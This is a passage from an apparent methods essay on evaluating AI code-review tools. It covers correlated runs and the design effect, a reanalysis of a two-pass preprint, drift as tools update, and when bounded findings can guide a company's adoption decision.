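If the 24 runs of each version were independent, the probability of a difference at least this large between two equally good versions (the p-value) would be 0.017, below the usual threshold of 0.05. But the runs were clearly not independent. In 12 of the 16 combinations of file and version, all three runs had the same result. An AI that finds a defect once will probably find it again, so the second and third runs add little information.

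Kwon therefore repeated the analysis with the file as the unit. Two passes did better on five files and equally well on the other three. If neither version were better, each of the five differences would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability that all five would go the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. The result is no longer significant. After a further correction for Kwon's four comparisons, the smallest p-value was 0.25.

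The loss of information follows the same formula as for pull requests from one team, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, which statisticians call the design effect. Here *m* is the number of runs per file, and *ρ* is the correlation between runs on the same file. Kwon's data have three runs per file and a *ρ* of about 0.5 for both versions, so the design effect is about 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. One version's 24 runs therefore give about as much information about its detection rate as 12 independent runs would. They would be equivalent to 24 independent runs if *ρ* were zero and to only eight if it were one.

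More runs on the same files would hardly help. With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of runs on eight files would be equivalent to no more than 16 independent runs, whereas one run on each of 24 different files would provide 24. Kwon also calculates that if a second pass improved the results on half of all files and never made them worse, a test with eight files would detect this less than 15 percent of the time, and a test with 15 files would detect it 80 percent of the time. Kwon therefore describes an effect as not observable with this design, and does not claim that there is none.

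The preprint has another problem besides its significance test. Most of the two-pass version's apparent benefit arose during its first pass, when both versions had the same instructions. After that pass, it had already found the defect in 20 of 24 runs, while the other version found it in 14. The second pass added only two finds, both in the same file. The earlier difference may have been due to chance or to a change in the models or their settings, which Kwon did not record.

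Kwon wrote the test material alone and changed the analysis after seeing the first results, though the preprint reports both analyses and the change went against its main finding. The preprint is weak evidence about whether a second pass helps, but the table is enough to show why its 24 runs could not answer that question.

Studies with people have the same problem. The regression by Tufano and colleagues has no term for the reviewer and treats each planted defect as a separate observation. A careful developer is probably more likely to find each defect in a program, so the results for the four or so defects in one review are not independent. If their correlation were 0.2, the design effect would be 1.6, and the interval for the odds ratio would widen from 0.50–1.98 to about 0.42–2.38. If developers had a 50 percent chance of finding a defect unaided, their chance with GPT-4's review could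 then be anywhere from 29 to 70 percent. Since 25 of the 29 developers worked in more than one condition, a model that compared each developer's results across conditions might recover some of this precision.

Researchers also need several programs if they want to generalise to other programs. If 200 developers all review the same program, the study can estimate precisely how much the AI helps with that program, but not how much it helps with others.

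### When the tool changes

Even a precise result may soon be out of date. On CRBugBench, the share of known bugs that AI reviewers named rose from 48 to 72 percent between February and July 2026.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* treats findings from a single study as evidence about one configuration, not about AI in general. Researchers have to record the model version, its settings and its instructions, and keep them fixed if they can. If a company updated the model without notice partway through a study, the result would be an average over two versions that nobody could identify.

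Some parts of a result may stay valid longer than others. In the earlier formula for assisted review, *c* is the share of defects that the AI names, *a* is the share of correct comments that people keep, and *d* is the share of the remaining defects that they find themselves. Researchers can measure *c* for a new model by running it on the old programs, but they need to recruit people to measure *a* and *d* again. They should keep some defects unpublished for testing new models, which may have seen published ones in training.

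The first row of the table below is roughly compatible with the results of Tufano and colleagues. The other two rows show invented results for a better tool.

| | AI names (*c*) | People keep (*a*) | People find unaided (*d*) | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tool | 42% | 81% | 28% | 50% |
| New tool, same behaviour | 80% | 81% | 28% | 70% |
| New tool, people trust it more and stop searching | 80% | 88% | 0% | 70% |

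If reviewers' behaviour stayed the same, the predicted detection rate with the new tool would be 70 percent. A new experiment could find exactly this rate even though reviewers had stopped looking for bugs. To test whether the old findings about behaviour still hold, researchers have to report *a* and *d* separately for each tool, preferably after stating what they expect.

Researchers can also vary the quality of the comments within one experiment. Tufano and colleagues gave some developers GPT-4's review and others the complete review. In both conditions, developers as a group commented on fewer distinct lines than unaided developers. A pattern that appears with two such different reviews is more likely to hold for models after GPT-4.

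Findings that don't depend on AI may last longest. A new model will not change how people respond to rare targets on mammograms or in luggage, but it might change how often reviewers encounter a defect, for example by removing most bugs before a person sees the code.

People's behaviour can also change while the tool stays the same. Tufano and colleagues mention that participants had no experience with tools that automate review and so may not have known how much to trust them. A developer who uses an AI reviewer every day may have learned which of its comments are usually wrong, or may have stopped checking them. A study could compare regular users with beginners on the same comments. If *a* and *d* differ greatly between the two groups, findings about beginners will probably become outdated quickly as more developers become regular users.

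### Can a bounded claim still guide a decision?

One objection to these limits is that a result that applies only to the exact conditions of a study is useless to everyone who did not take part. No study will include a particular company's code and reviewers together with next month's model. If taken literally, the limits would also prevent doctors from using the results of clinical trials, since no trial includes their future patients.

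A bounded claim states only what the study itself supports, but researchers can extend it to untested conditions if other evidence justifies doing so. Such evidence includes knowledge of the mechanism. For example, if an AI comments on a fixed share of sound functions, most of its comments will be wrong when defects are rare enough. This follows from arithmetic, so it applies to any tool that behaves this way and doesn't need to be retested for each new model.

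A plausible mechanism is much weaker evidence than a known one. CAD for mammograms had a plausible mechanism, but clinical records did not show the expected benefit. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers describe the expected mechanism and how it could fail before they collect data, then gather evidence about it from screen recordings, chat logs and interviews. An experiment can also test a mechanism directly. If AI comments help mainly by pointing reviewers to the right lines, a list of the same lines without explanations should help almost as much. If it does, researchers could expect a similar benefit from any tool that identifies the right lines, whatever model it uses.

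Replication is the other main reason to widen a claim. If an AI's comments help students who review Java, professionals who review Python, and reviewers at two companies that use different models, a third company can reasonably expect some benefit too, even though nobody has studied its code. Failed replications are also useful because they show where the claim no longer holds. Claims about the size of the benefit need more caution. The same guidelines cite evidence that replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the originals. A company that reads a single report of a 20-point gain should perhaps plan for 10 points or less.

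Even an uncertain result can help with some decisions. Mukundan and colleagues propose a "Validity Case", a document that links the evidence for a specific claim to the uses it permits. They designed it for AI systems that make claims about people, such as job applicants, but the principle also applies to review tools. When the evidence falls short, an institution may narrow the permitted use instead of abandoning the system. Uncertainty has to restrict a use only when that use would be justified under some of the remaining possibilities but not others.

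Suppose a company has only the result from Tufano and colleagues and assumes that the range of 33 to 66 percent also applies to its own reviewers. Wherever the true value lies in that range, the company could reasonably try the tool on low-risk code, with a second reviewer who doesn't see the AI's comments. The second reviewer would limit the harm if the tool made the first one worse, and the company would learn how well the tool works on its own code. Replacing the second reviewer with the tool to save money could be justified only if the true value were near the top of the range, and the experiment gives no reason to think it is.
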